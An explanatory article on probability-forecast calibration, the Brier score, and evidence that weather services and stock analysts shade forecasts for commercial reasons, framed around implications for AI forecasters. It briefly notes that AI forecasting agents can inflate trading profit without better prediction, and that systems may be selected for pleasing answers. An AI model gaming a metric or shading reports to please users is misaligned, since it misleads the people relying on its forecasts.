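# Commercial incentives to publish miscalibrated forecasts, and what they imply for AI forecasters

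## What is a calibrated forecast, and how can one tell a mistaken forecast from a shaded one?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults this year. Weather services, banks, consultants and, more recently, AI systems produce such forecasts, and many of these providers earn money from the people who read them. A provider whose customers want accuracy has good reason to publish its best estimate. But customers sometimes prefer a forecast that leans a certain way, and the provider may then earn more by publishing the number they prefer. *Shading* means publishing a forecast that differs from one's best estimate because doing so earns more money.

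Shading is hard to prove, because an incompetent forecaster can publish the same numbers in good faith. Statistics can establish that a set of forecasts is biased, and by how much, but establishing why requires evidence about what the forecaster believed.

### Calibration and resolution

A single probability forecast is almost impossible to fault. If it rains after a forecast of 10%, that may just have been the one day in ten. So people who check forecasts look at many of them together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, of the events given a probability of 20%, about 20% happen, and so on for every probability used. Here is an invented record of 100 daily rain forecasts:

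| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 30% |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but so is a rival who knows only that it rains on 30 days in 100 (the *base rate*) and therefore quotes 30% every day. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), which checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts, describes base-rate forecasts as "well calibrated, but not sharp". They are nearly useless to a builder choosing between Tuesday and Thursday for pouring concrete, because they give the same number for both days.

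The rival lacks *resolution*, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of meteorologists, points out that resolution does not depend on the stated probabilities being right. If the first forecaster had written 20% wherever the table has 10%, the forecasts would still separate the sixty driest days from the rest.

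Real records vary by chance. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of sixty days should expect six wet days. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of that count is about 2.3, so eight or nine wet days would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the usual way to combine calibration and resolution into one number in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to score forecasters by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. (Brier added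 the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure; the figures here use the modern version, which counts only the gap for rain.) On ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the Weather Bureau forecaster scored about 0.095, while quoting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

In the invented table the forecaster scores 0.134 and the base-rate rival, again, 0.21. To see where the difference comes from, one can split the score into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973:

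Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

The algebra is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Take all the days on which the forecaster stated a probability f, and let q be the fraction of them on which it rained. The average squared gap on those days is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

Miscalibration is the average of (f − q)² over all the groups of days. The average of q(1 − q) is the uncertainty minus the resolution. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on how often it rains, which the forecaster can't control. Resolution is the average squared distance of each group's q from the base rate. In the table, miscalibration is zero, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and resolution is 0.076, so the total is 0 + 0.21 − 0.076 = 0.134.

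Suppose the forecaster now writes 20% instead of 10%. Miscalibration rises to 0.006 and the score to 0.140, but resolution does not change. A customer who kept records could learn to read "20%" as 10% and recover the original forecasts. If the forecaster instead writes 40% for all eighty of the 10% and 40% days, the customer cannot separate the two groups again, however many records they keep. Resolution drops to 0.0625, miscalibration reaches 0.0405, and the score rises to 0.188, which is not much better than the rival's.

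Miscalibration can be large enough to cancel a forecaster's real skill. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the example of a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of day, with true chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster reports the first five chances correctly but says 100% when the true chance is 55%. Miscalibration (0.034) then exceeds resolution (0.029), so a constant forecast of 30% would get a better Brier score.

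These components are estimates. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports agreement on what the three components mean but continuing debate about their exact form. In Siegert's simulations, with 250 forecasts at a time, the traditional estimate of miscalibration was about 0.003 too high on average. One should therefore expect to measure a small miscalibration even in a forecaster who has none.

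### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give, a rule is strictly proper if the true belief is the only report that achieves the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and reports r. With probability p it rains and the penalty is (1 − r)²; otherwise the penalty is r². The expected score is

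p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the second term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r = p.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 5% but publishes 20%. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Shading adds 0.15² = 0.0225, which raises the expected penalty by almost half, to 0.07. If it does rain, however, the shaded forecast receives a penalty of 0.64, compared with about 0.90 for the honest one. The increase from shading shows up only over a run of days, most of them dry.

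That formula also explains why a proper score does not eliminate shading. The penalty grows with the square of the lean: moving from 5% to 6% adds 0.0001, while moving from 5% to 20%, a lean fifteen times as large, adds 225 times as much. Suppose customers pay an extra amount b per unit of lean, and the forecaster loses an amount c per unit of Brier score. The most profitable lean is then b/(2c), which is above zero whenever b is. Raising the stakes on accuracy makes the lean smaller but does not remove it. For many commercial forecasters, no money depends on the score, so c is zero and the score does not discourage shading.

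Other measures of success track forecasting skill less well than the Brier score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast prediction-market outcomes, contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events without predicting any better.

### What the score leaves out

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated three things people may mean by a good forecast. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what happens. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast in their decisions. The Brier score and all its components measure quality.

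A forecast can have high quality but little value, as in JWGFVR's example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value. Consistency is the type of goodness that matters for shading, but outsiders cannot see it. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) called it the only type wholly under the forecaster's control. They examined 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and reported on quality at length, but they could report nothing about consistency because they had no access to what the forecasters thought.

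Meteorologists call inconsistency *hedging*. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) defines it as any difference between the forecaster's judgement and the forecast. This is broader than shading, because the difference need not benefit anyone. Murphy even called the habit of leaving out uncertainty altogether, as in "rain tomorrow", "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted in Brown, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*).

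Researchers can examine AI forecasters more closely than human ones. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model to search for news and then state probabilities. They split its shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, the difference between the probability that the evidence it found supports and the one it reported. In controlled swaps, they varied the evidence separately from the model reading it, which is hard to do with a human forecaster. A reporting gap is not necessarily shading, because the model may have weighed the evidence badly.

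### Four causes of miscalibration

The most ordinary cause of miscalibration is lack of skill. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts in which the observed frequencies suggested a relationship with the stated probabilities, but not a close enough one. Brier's account doesn't involve a customer, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

Rounding and software rules can also make forecasts look miscalibrated. Bickel and colleagues learned that the US National Weather Service does not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displays 10%, so they read a blank as zero. Some of those blanks may have stood for an honest 10%, which would make the service look too dry in the statistics. The Weather Channel, a commercial provider, artificially avoided 50%. A badly chosen target can also distort forecasts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart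 and Loveday, 2026) examines SEEPS, a score that weather centres widely use to grade rainfall forecasts, and finds that it can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates, and much drier ones in wet climates, when the underlying probabilities are identical. A team that tuned its system to SEEPS could therefore end up forecasting rain in the desert without any commercial motive. In AI training, Ye and colleagues showed that a common step, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts, can pull a model's probabilities away from what its evidence supports. This step made the probabilities worse while hardly changing how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right.

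A forecaster may also deliberately lean towards the less harmful error. Unexpected fog at an airport does far more harm than a false alarm, and JWGFVR accepts that overforecasting may be justified there. The case for it is weaker when the forecast is a probability. If fog without precautions costs the airport twenty times as much as the precautions do, the airport should take them whenever the chance of fog exceeds 5%, and it can apply that rule itself to an honest probability. A padded probability includes the forecaster's guess about the airport's costs, and an airline with different costs gets the same padding.

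Finally, a forecaster may shade a forecast because customers, clients or employers reward it. This can look identical to well-meant caution. A forecaster who raises a 5% chance of rain to 20% so that nobody is caught without an umbrella publishes the same number as one who does it to avoid complaints and keep viewers. The same forecaster may well have both motives.

### What would show a commercial motive

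A large sample can show whether a forecaster is biased. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 independent days and it rains on five of them, the count is nearly four standard deviations below the expected 20, so chance is a poor explanation. But all four causes of the bias remain possible. A bias in the profitable direction is only weak evidence of shading, because an honest error may happen to run in that direction too. The same applies to the "wet bias" of some weather forecasts, which give a higher chance of rain than the observed frequency supports.

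An admission of shading is the most direct evidence of motive. It is strongest when it comes from someone who set the published numbers and had nothing to gain by admitting it, and weaker when it comes from a competitor or at second hand. Even strong admissions tend to be vague about the size of the bias. "We lean a little wet" could mean overstating the chance of rain by two percentage points or twenty, so the bias also has to be measured.

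Private forecasts that are more accurate than the published ones are stronger evidence that the forecaster knew the published ones were off. The forecasts compared must be made at the same time from the same information, and there must be enough of them that luck doesn't explain the difference. This comparison shows that the forecaster was inconsistent, but not why. An airport forecaster who overstates the chance of fog for safety's sake also has a more accurate private forecast, so further evidence is needed to connect the gap to money.

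The connection between pay and bias is clearest when pay changes, information stays the same, and the bias moves with the pay. An experiment can isolate the effect of pay by assigning payment schemes at random. Outside the laboratory, pay and information usually change together. For example, an analyst whose bank wins a company's business may also get to know the company better. Researchers therefore have to look for a change in the rules, or for forecasters who see the same data but are paid by different parties. Bias can also follow pay without anyone shading a forecast, because a firm that profits from optimism can hire people who are sincerely optimistic. Customers are still misled, but rules against dishonesty would not prevent it. This kind of selection may matter more than shading for AI forecasters, because a buyer can choose among systems by how much users like the answers, whether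 or not any of those systems has private beliefs that its forecasts could misreport.

These tests apply to weather services, stock analysts, project forecasters and AI systems. If there is no admission, no better private number and no change in pay, the cause of a forecast's bias remains unknown.

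## Do commercial weather services overstate the chance of rain?

The Weather Channel, an American cable network and website, overstated the chance of rain in the mid-2000s, mostly on days when rain was unlikely. When its website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Most of its higher same-day probabilities were accurate, and its later record is mixed. Some other commercial forecasters have understated the chance of rain. There is much less evidence that The Weather Channel overstated it for money, and most of that evidence comes from one remark by a meteorologist who worked there.

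### What a 20% chance of rain meant

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) copied the rain forecasts from weather.com every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They chose one city in each American state, then dropped eight cities whose nearest weather station was too far away or at too different an altitude. That left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts, each giving the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on a day up to nine days ahead.

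Readers could trust The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain. Its lower forecasts were less reliable, especially 20%, the most common forecast. It gave that forecast 4,930 times. Rain would have followed about 990 of those forecasts if they had been calibrated, but it followed only about 270. For a sample of that size, Bickel and Kim's test allows an observed frequency between 18.5% and 21.5%, so luck doesn't plausibly explain the gap, even though one storm can bring rain to several cities at once.

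Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23.2%, but rain fell 18.0% of the time, a wet bias of 5.2 percentage points. Most of that bias, about 4.1 points, came from the 20% forecasts, which made up 28% of the total and were 14.5 points too high. The overall bias was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points from October to March.

Two details of the method affect how far to trust the same-day figure. The Weather Channel used the highest hourly chance of rain as its forecast for the whole twelve hours. Rain at some point in the twelve hours is at least as likely as rain in any single hour, so this rule should have made the forecasts understate the chance of rain, if anything. But Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts in the late morning and counted only the rain that fell afterwards. If the published number still reflected the early hours, their count exaggerates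 the same-day excess. The next-day forecasts avoid this problem, and they overstated the chance of rain by 3.4 points.

The bias only slightly worsened the overall score. The same-day forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.095, and replacing every 20% forecast with 5.5% would have lowered it only to about 0.089. A company that tracked its average accuracy could easily have missed the bias or decided it didn't matter.

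### The authors' explanation: an editing tool

Bickel and Kim worked closely with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel, and what they learned suggested that the miscalibration came from how forecasts were edited. They did not blame commercial incentives. Forecasters there started from computer guidance and edited the description of the weather rather than the probabilities, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 25% as nearly the same.

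Such a tool could produce a wet bias without anyone intending it. In an invented example, the computer guidance gives a 35% chance of rain, but the forecaster thinks the chance is closer to 5% and changes the description to a dry one. The tool makes the smallest change that fits the new description, lowering the chance to just under 30%. The website then shows a number far above the forecaster's own estimate. Bickel and Kim did not follow individual edits, and they offered the tool only as a possible cause.

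This explanation fits some of the evidence well. It would explain why the worst errors were in forecasts below 30%, and why same-day and next-day forecasts of 10% were oddly rare. Forecasters' personal habits fit the evidence less well. Wasatch Weather Weenies (2016), a weather blog, notes that some meteorologists tend to overforecast rain and others to underforecast it, and that these habits often cancel out in a team. When a whole company's forecasts err in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something its forecasters share, such as their software.

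The forecasters also shared an employer. A company that feared complaints about surprise rain would want much the same pattern, with low chances raised, high ones left alone and the largest upward bias in the months when people have picnics and barbecues. Summer showers may also have given forecasters more opportunities to edit, so the seasonal difference doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

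The long-range forecasts suggest that not every overstatement is intentional. Staff rarely adjusted forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5.2 percentage points, the same as the same-day forecasts. This was partly because the computer system gave a 60% chance of rain almost a quarter of the time. People had built and tuned that system, but no forecaster was raising the number to avoid complaints about a particular day.

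### The larger study

Bickel and colleagues extended the work to 12.8 million forecasts at 734 weather stations, from November 2008 to October 2010. One of the researchers, Eric Floehr, had been collecting forecasts since 2002 for ForecastWatch, a site that checks them against the weather. The team added forecasts from the National Weather Service, the government forecaster, and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. They left out same-day forecasts, for which the earlier study had found The Weather Channel's 20% chance of rain to be far off.

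The table gives the average stated chance of rain minus the observed frequency, in percentage points. A plus sign means too wet.

| Provider and period | 1 day ahead | 3 days | 7 days | 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06, all year | +3.4 | +3.1 | −1.5 | +5.2 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10, October–March | +3.2 | −2.0 | −5.0 | +2.3 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10, April–September | +0.6 | −2.6 | −4.3 | +2.8 |
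| National Weather Service, October–March | −1.7 | −5.0 | – | – |
| National Weather Service, April–September | −3.0 | −6.0 | – | – |
| CustomWeather, October–March | −3.0 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| CustomWeather, April–September | −6.4 | −1.7 | −4.2 | −3.9 |

The Weather Channel still slightly overstated the chance of rain one day ahead, but it understated the chance three to seven days ahead. Its next-day overstatement fell from 6.4 points to 0.6 in the warm season and rose from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool season. This comparison is rough because the studies used different places and collected forecasts at different times of day. Still, a company that was overstating the chance of rain to protect summer outings is unlikely to have stopped in summer and continued in winter. It may have changed its software between the studies, as Bickel and Kim had hoped it would.

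However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the later data, when The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time. Understatement at 70% would offset overstatement at 20%, so the bias in low probabilities may have persisted even though the average was small.

The National Weather Service was not perfectly calibrated either, although popular accounts contrast its unbiased forecasts with commercial ones that overstate the chance of rain. Only its next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% passed the calibration test, though those of 20% and 30% came close. Its forecasts were too low on average, which may be partly because the study counted days with no displayed probability as 0%. If the service had estimated a 10% chance of rain on a quarter of all days but chosen not to display it, counting those days as zero would lower the average forecast by 2.5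 percentage points, about the size of the next-day shortfall.

A profit motive does not by itself make a forecaster overstate the chance of rain. CustomWeather also had customers to please, yet its next-day summer forecasts understated the chance of rain and were the most biased of any in the study.

Accuracy does not seem to explain which service was most popular either. In the Northeast, where The Weather Channel and the National Weather Service forecast the same hours with the same lead time, the Weather Service's skill scores were 11% to 25% higher in the cool season. Yet The Weather Channel's site, weather.com, was the most popular source of online weather, with more than 41 million users a month. Convenience may explain its popularity, but the company could still lead the market without having the best rain forecasts.

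According to Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take 50% as a sign that the forecaster didn't know. But 50% is a strong statement, since it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse. The company was therefore willing to move a probability away from its best estimate because of how the audience would take it. This is not a wet bias, since a 50% could become either 40% or 60%, and the study does not connect the policy with revenue.

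### Bruce Rose's remark

Rose, who had helped with both studies, also provided the best-known evidence of motive. The statistician and writer Nate Silver quoted him in 2012 in *The Signal and the Noise* and in a New York Times article, "The Weatherman Is Not a Moron". Rose told Silver that a forecast with "zero bias in precipitation" would mean trouble for the company. According to Silver, viewers treat a low chance of rain as no chance and are upset when it rains, and The Weather Channel openly admitted to exaggerating low probabilities for that reason.

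This is good evidence for an admission. Rose knew how the company produced its numbers and had nothing obvious to gain from the remark, which also matches the direction of the measured bias. But the remark doesn't include how large the bias was, or who chose it and when. "Trouble" could mean lost viewers, angry messages or a damaged reputation, and it is easy to infer, but not stated, that these would reduce revenue. The remark is also in some tension with the explanation that Bickel and Kim had reached four years earlier with Rose's help, in which the bias looked like a by-product of software.

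Both accounts could be true. The tool may have created the bias, and the company may have seen little reason to fix an error that spared it complaints. The bias would then have served the company's interests without anyone exaggerating a particular forecast. Neither study has the evidence needed to distinguish this from deliberate exaggeration, which would be either the forecasters' own probabilities from before the software changed them or a record of the company deciding to leave the tool alone.

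The evidence for a commercial motive comes mostly from Rose's remark, as reported by Silver. The only other evidence is the policy on 50% and the convenient direction of the bias. Together, they make a commercial motive probable, but how much of the 14.5-point excess it explains is unknown. The measurements don't depend on the remark, and the remark is not evidence about any other company.

### Local television

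*Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, a trade-press article from Next TV, attributed 35% to 40% of a typical local station's revenue to news and about 30% of that to weather, or more than a tenth of the total. Many stations found that long-range forecasts drew viewers, and by some estimates two-thirds of stations offered forecasts for seven days or more.

Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) tested the forecasts available to the public in Oklahoma City in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*. From January 1994 to March 1995, they recorded the evening forecasts of three television stations, along with those of a newspaper and the National Weather Service. They did not name the four media sources, only two of which gave numerical chances of rain for the whole week. The other two used pictures or phrases such as "kind of crummy", which can't be scored.

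Over 321 days, both sources understated the chance of rain, generally by more at longer ranges. When they forecast a 0% chance one day ahead, it rained 3% to 4% of the time. When they did so seven days ahead, it rained about 20% of the time. For one source, rain was slightly more common after a seven-day forecast of 0% than after one of 20%. By seven days, both sources had worse Brier scores than they would have had by forecasting the long-run average every day. Demas (2002), in *The Myth of the Five-Day Forecast*, likewise found that stations in Columbus, Ohio, were very accurate within 48 hours, so the problem may be less with local forecasters than with how far ahead they forecast.

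If long-range forecasts draw viewers, a station has a commercial reason to publish seven-day numbers that it cannot justify, but that is a different fault from overstating the chance of rain. Brooks and colleagues suspected that media forecasters might care more about ratings than accuracy, but they also suggested that the forecasters might never have checked their own record. They raised ratings as a possible explanation for poor forecasts with a *dry* bias, while Silver used viewers' complaints to explain a *wet* one. Because a commercial motive could explain a bias in either direction, it needs separate evidence.

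Evidence that local stations overstate the chance of rain includes an amateur record from the Kansas City area. PRI's *bad weather* (2008) reported that a fifth-grade pupil, Stefanie Eggleston, and her father recorded the 10 p.m. newscast on every local network for seven months and also noted the National Weather Service forecast. They concluded that forecasters were worse than people might think. A blog post, Bad Mom Good Mom's *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008), objected that the published account did not explain its statistics, and that a thermometer near a warm rock or house foundation could introduce errors, though the second objection does not apply to the rain forecasts.

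A bigger difficulty for rain is the size of the sample. Silver's book reports that when some local stations forecast a 100% chance of rain, it rained only about 70% of the time. Seven months contain about 210 evenings. If a station gave a 100% chance on twenty of them, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of ten points. A single dry day would show that 100% was too high, but twenty forecasts are too few to measure the excess well, and one city can't represent the country. Silver also reports that it rained about 10% of the time when local stations gave no chance of rain, so these forecasts look overconfident at both extremes rather than biased toward rain.

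### Does surprise rain justify a wetter number?

The usual defence of a wet bias is that people hate surprise rain far more than surprise sunshine. The Irish Times' *Person caught in downpour while cutting the grass* (2026) reported one complaint about surprise rain to Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, which had given a chance of rain below 5%. But if a forecaster's 5% is well calibrated, it will rain one time in twenty after that forecast, and some people will be caught in it.

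*Which forecast errors matter most?* (Sauter and Wapler, 2026) found some evidence that people judge a wrong forecast more harshly when the weather turns out worse than predicted than when it turns out better. Sauter and Wapler, who work for the German weather service, set up posters and ballot boxes at two of its open days, in Offenbach in 2024 and Hamburg in 2025. Visitors read short stories in which they had planned an outing and the forecast was wrong, then graded the forecast from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient). The average grade was 3.85 when the weather was worse than forecast, and 3.36 when they had cancelled their plans for bad weather that was milder than forecast or never came. In one pair of stories, the forecast put the bad weather in the wrong place. The average grade was 3.69 when the bad weather reached the visitor and 3.17 when it occurred elsewhere.

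The visitors cast 1,424 votes, but people who spend a Saturday at a weather service are not representative of the public. The visitors also saw the stories in a fixed order, which may have affected the grades.

Even taken at face value, a gap of half a grade is too small to support the defence. If a correct forecast would get a 1, a miss is 2.85 grades worse and a false alarm is 2.36 grades worse. To get the best average grade, a forecaster should then announce rain only when its chance exceeds 2.36/(2.36 + 2.85), or about 45%. If a correct forecast would get only a 3, the threshold is still about 30%. Both thresholds are far above 5%, although their exact values mean little, because the calculation assumes that the grades are evenly spaced and the posters showed plain forecasts without probabilities.

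Another way to test the defence is to work out how a shaded forecast changes people's decisions. Suppose a market trader can cover a stall at a cost of 1, and would lose 10 if rain caught it uncovered. Covering it saves money on average when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5% but the forecaster publishes 20%, the trader covers the stall every time, which costs 100 over 100 such days. Leaving it uncovered would have cost 10 on each of five wet days, or 50 in all, so the shaded forecast has doubled the trader's costs.

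Other users lose nothing. The table gives the cost over 100 days with a true chance of 5%, when protection costs 1 a day.

| Loss if rain catches the user unprotected | Acts above | Cost with an honest 5% | Cost with a published 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20 (never protects) | 20 (never protects) |
| 10 | 10% | 50 (never protects) | 100 (always protects) |
| 50 | 2% | 100 (always protects) | 100 (always protects) |

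Shading a forecast misleads only the users whose threshold for acting lies between the true chance and the published one. Users can correct for a uniform lean by keeping records, but records would not help the trader if the editing tool raised both 2% and 12% chances to 20%.

The defence works better for people who treat small probabilities as zero. Someone with 50 at stake who reads 5% as "no rain" and never protects would lose 250 over the 100 days, when protecting every day would cost 100. A published 20% might save that person 150, but the trader who took the number literally would lose money. A forecaster could help both by publishing 5% and adding that anything that must not get wet should be covered.

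### Attractions that want fewer rain clouds

Some businesses lose money when a forecast looks too wet. In March 2026 Chester Zoo, in north-west England, took a complaint to the Met Office, the British national weather service, on behalf of more than 80 outdoor attractions. They objected to weather apps that summarise 24 hours with a single rain-cloud symbol even when much of the day is dry, which they said could cost some venues up to £137,000 in a day. In July the zoo hosted a meeting of the Met Office, government officials and the heads of 16 large attractions. According to Chester Zoo (2026), the group objected to how the forecasts were displayed, not to their accuracy, because a brief overnight shower can appear as an all-day washout.

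*Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey by the zoo and Navigate, a tourism consultancy, in which 60% of attractions reported lower visitor numbers after a "poorly displayed forecast" and some reported losing more than half their visitors. The campaigners want a Norwegian-style display to replace the single daily symbol. In a Met Office statement after the meeting, *Weather intelligence has the power to help people plan great days out*, the zoo's chief operating officer said that one rain icon can determine whether a family stays at home. These figures come from businesses that want the change, and families also stay at home because of actual rain, so the effect of the icon is uncertain.

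The request is reasonable, since a display that separated night from day would give visitors more information than a single cloud icon. But forecasts that simply predicted less rain would serve the same financial interest, and a forecaster that depended on tourism for its income would have a reason to supply them. People who get soaked push forecasters to predict more rain. Whether a commercial forecaster predicts too much rain or too little probably depends on who pays it and who complains to it.

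### What newer accuracy figures can show

Public accuracy tables are a poor way to detect a wet bias. ForecastAdvisor, a comparison site, grades rain forecasts by the percentage of icons and text descriptions that are correct. In one of its tables, Microsoft scores 86.6% on icons and The Weather Channel 86.3%. If an app shows a dry icon for both a 5% and a 20% chance of rain, raising a 5% forecast to 20% doesn't change its icon score. Where it rains one day in five, an app that never showed a rain icon would score about 80%.

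AccuWeather's *Analysis of Combined One- to Five-Day-Out Global Temperature...* (2020) ranks AccuWeather, a commercial forecaster, as the most accurate provider of temperature and rain forecasts for 2015 to 2018. Regardless of who paid for the analysis, AccuWeather would have had little reason to post it on its own website if it had ranked poorly. Ranking first also doesn't show that AccuWeather's low rain probabilities are calibrated, because the most accurate of several providers can still publish 20% when it should publish 5%.

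The Weather Channel measurements described above end in October 2010, so we can't tell from them how often it rains today when its app gives a 20% chance. Finding out would not be difficult. Bickel and Kim collected most of their data with a spreadsheet macro, and the remaining work is to group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with hourly rain records. A new analysis should include same-day forecasts, which the larger study left out.

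## Why are stock analysts' forecasts often optimistic, and who gains?

Early in the year, stock analysts at banks and brokers tend to forecast higher profits than companies go on to report. By the day of the results, they have often cut their forecasts to slightly below what the companies report. High forecasts help to sell shares, and a low final forecast lets a company announce that it has beaten expectations. Some of the optimism is probably sincere, but the evidence of a commercial motive is stronger than it is for rain forecasts, because researchers can compare forecasts of the same companies' profits from thousands of analysts whose employers earn their money in different ways.

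Most stock analysts' forecasts are single numbers rather than probabilities, so the Brier score doesn't apply. Analysts usually forecast earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The bias of these forecasts is the average gap between the forecast and the reported figure. Analysts also recommend buying, holding or selling a share, and many publish a target price they expect the share to reach.

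### How banks and brokers pay for research

A *sell-side analyst* works for a bank or broker and writes research for clients who may trade through the firm. In the United States, most clients, such as pension funds and mutual funds, do not pay for this research directly. The firm covers the cost with money from its businesses, mainly investment banking and trading, so it has a reason to value research that helps those businesses.

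Investment banks earn fees by *underwriting* a company's new shares, which means setting the price and finding buyers. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues point out in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (2005) that a company unhappy with an analyst's opinion may take its business to another bank.

Brokers earn a commission when clients trade, and good news tends to generate more trading than bad. Any investor can act on a positive forecast by buying, but only investors who already own the share or pay to borrow it can act on a negative one by selling.

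Company managers also pressure analysts. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) reports that managers often call analysts to complain about low ratings and tend to deny access to those who don't give positive ones. Without that access, analysts have one less source of information.

Analysts' careers can benefit from either optimism or accuracy. Optimism may please an employer, but fund managers have good reason to want accurate research, and they vote for the best analysts in an annual poll run by the magazine *Institutional Investor*.

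*Broker Trading Volume*, a study of 18 large American brokers from 2011 to 2015, measured the commission pressure on analysts directly. When an analyst's forecast was higher than other analysts' forecasts, the analyst's firm handled a slightly larger share of the trading in that stock over the next few days. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised the firm's share by about 1% of its average, so a firm that usually handled 5% of the trading would handle 5.05%. The same move in accuracy raised the share by about 1.3%, but accuracy takes much more work to achieve than optimism.

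The same study found that analysts whose optimistic forecasts had attracted more trading in one year became more optimistic in the next. This is roughly what one would expect if analysts were shading their forecasts to attract trading. Sincere optimists would have no reason to raise their forecasts because earlier ones had attracted trading, unless they took their clients' enthusiasm as a sign that they had been right.

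Analysts also acknowledge the pressure. In a survey that *Broker Trading Volume* cites, 44% said that success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions was "very important" to their pay. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) quotes an analyst who said that colleagues were "very, very reluctant" to upset the investment bankers, who bring in much more profit. In neither case did analysts admit to publishing a number they did not believe.

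### Optimistic analysts got better jobs

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, had no data on analysts' pay, so they tracked which firms the analysts worked for. Their data covered 12,336 analysts at 619 firms between 1983 and 2000. Each year they classed the ten or so firms with the most winners in the *Institutional Investor* poll as high-status. They counted a move from any other firm to one of these as a promotion, and the reverse as a demotion.

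They scored optimism by how often, over three years, an analyst's earnings forecasts were above the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same company. For accuracy, they ranked each analyst against others covering the same company, so that covering an unpredictable business didn't lower an analyst's score. The table compares the chances of analysts at the extremes with those of other analysts.

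| Analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic 10% | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Least optimistic 10% | 6% lower (could be chance) | 10% higher (could be chance) |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower (could be chance) |
| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |

The figures for optimism compare analysts of similar accuracy. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at lower-status firms moved up in a given year, and a 90% increase raises that to a little over 5%. But pay at the top firms could exceed $15 million a year.

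Firms did not clearly punish pessimism. Hong and Kubik's explanation is that analysts who stand out as optimists bring in new buyers, whereas being very negative rather than slightly negative makes little difference to a firm.

Underwriting cannot explain all of the reward for optimism. On average, only about 3% of the companies an analyst covered had recently sold shares through the analyst's firm, and few lower-status firms did much underwriting. When analysts covered more of these client companies, optimism protected them more from demotion and inaccuracy hurt them less, though the evidence for both differences was fairly weak. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market boom of 1996–2000, when being among the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the yearly chance of demotion by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points in 1986–95.

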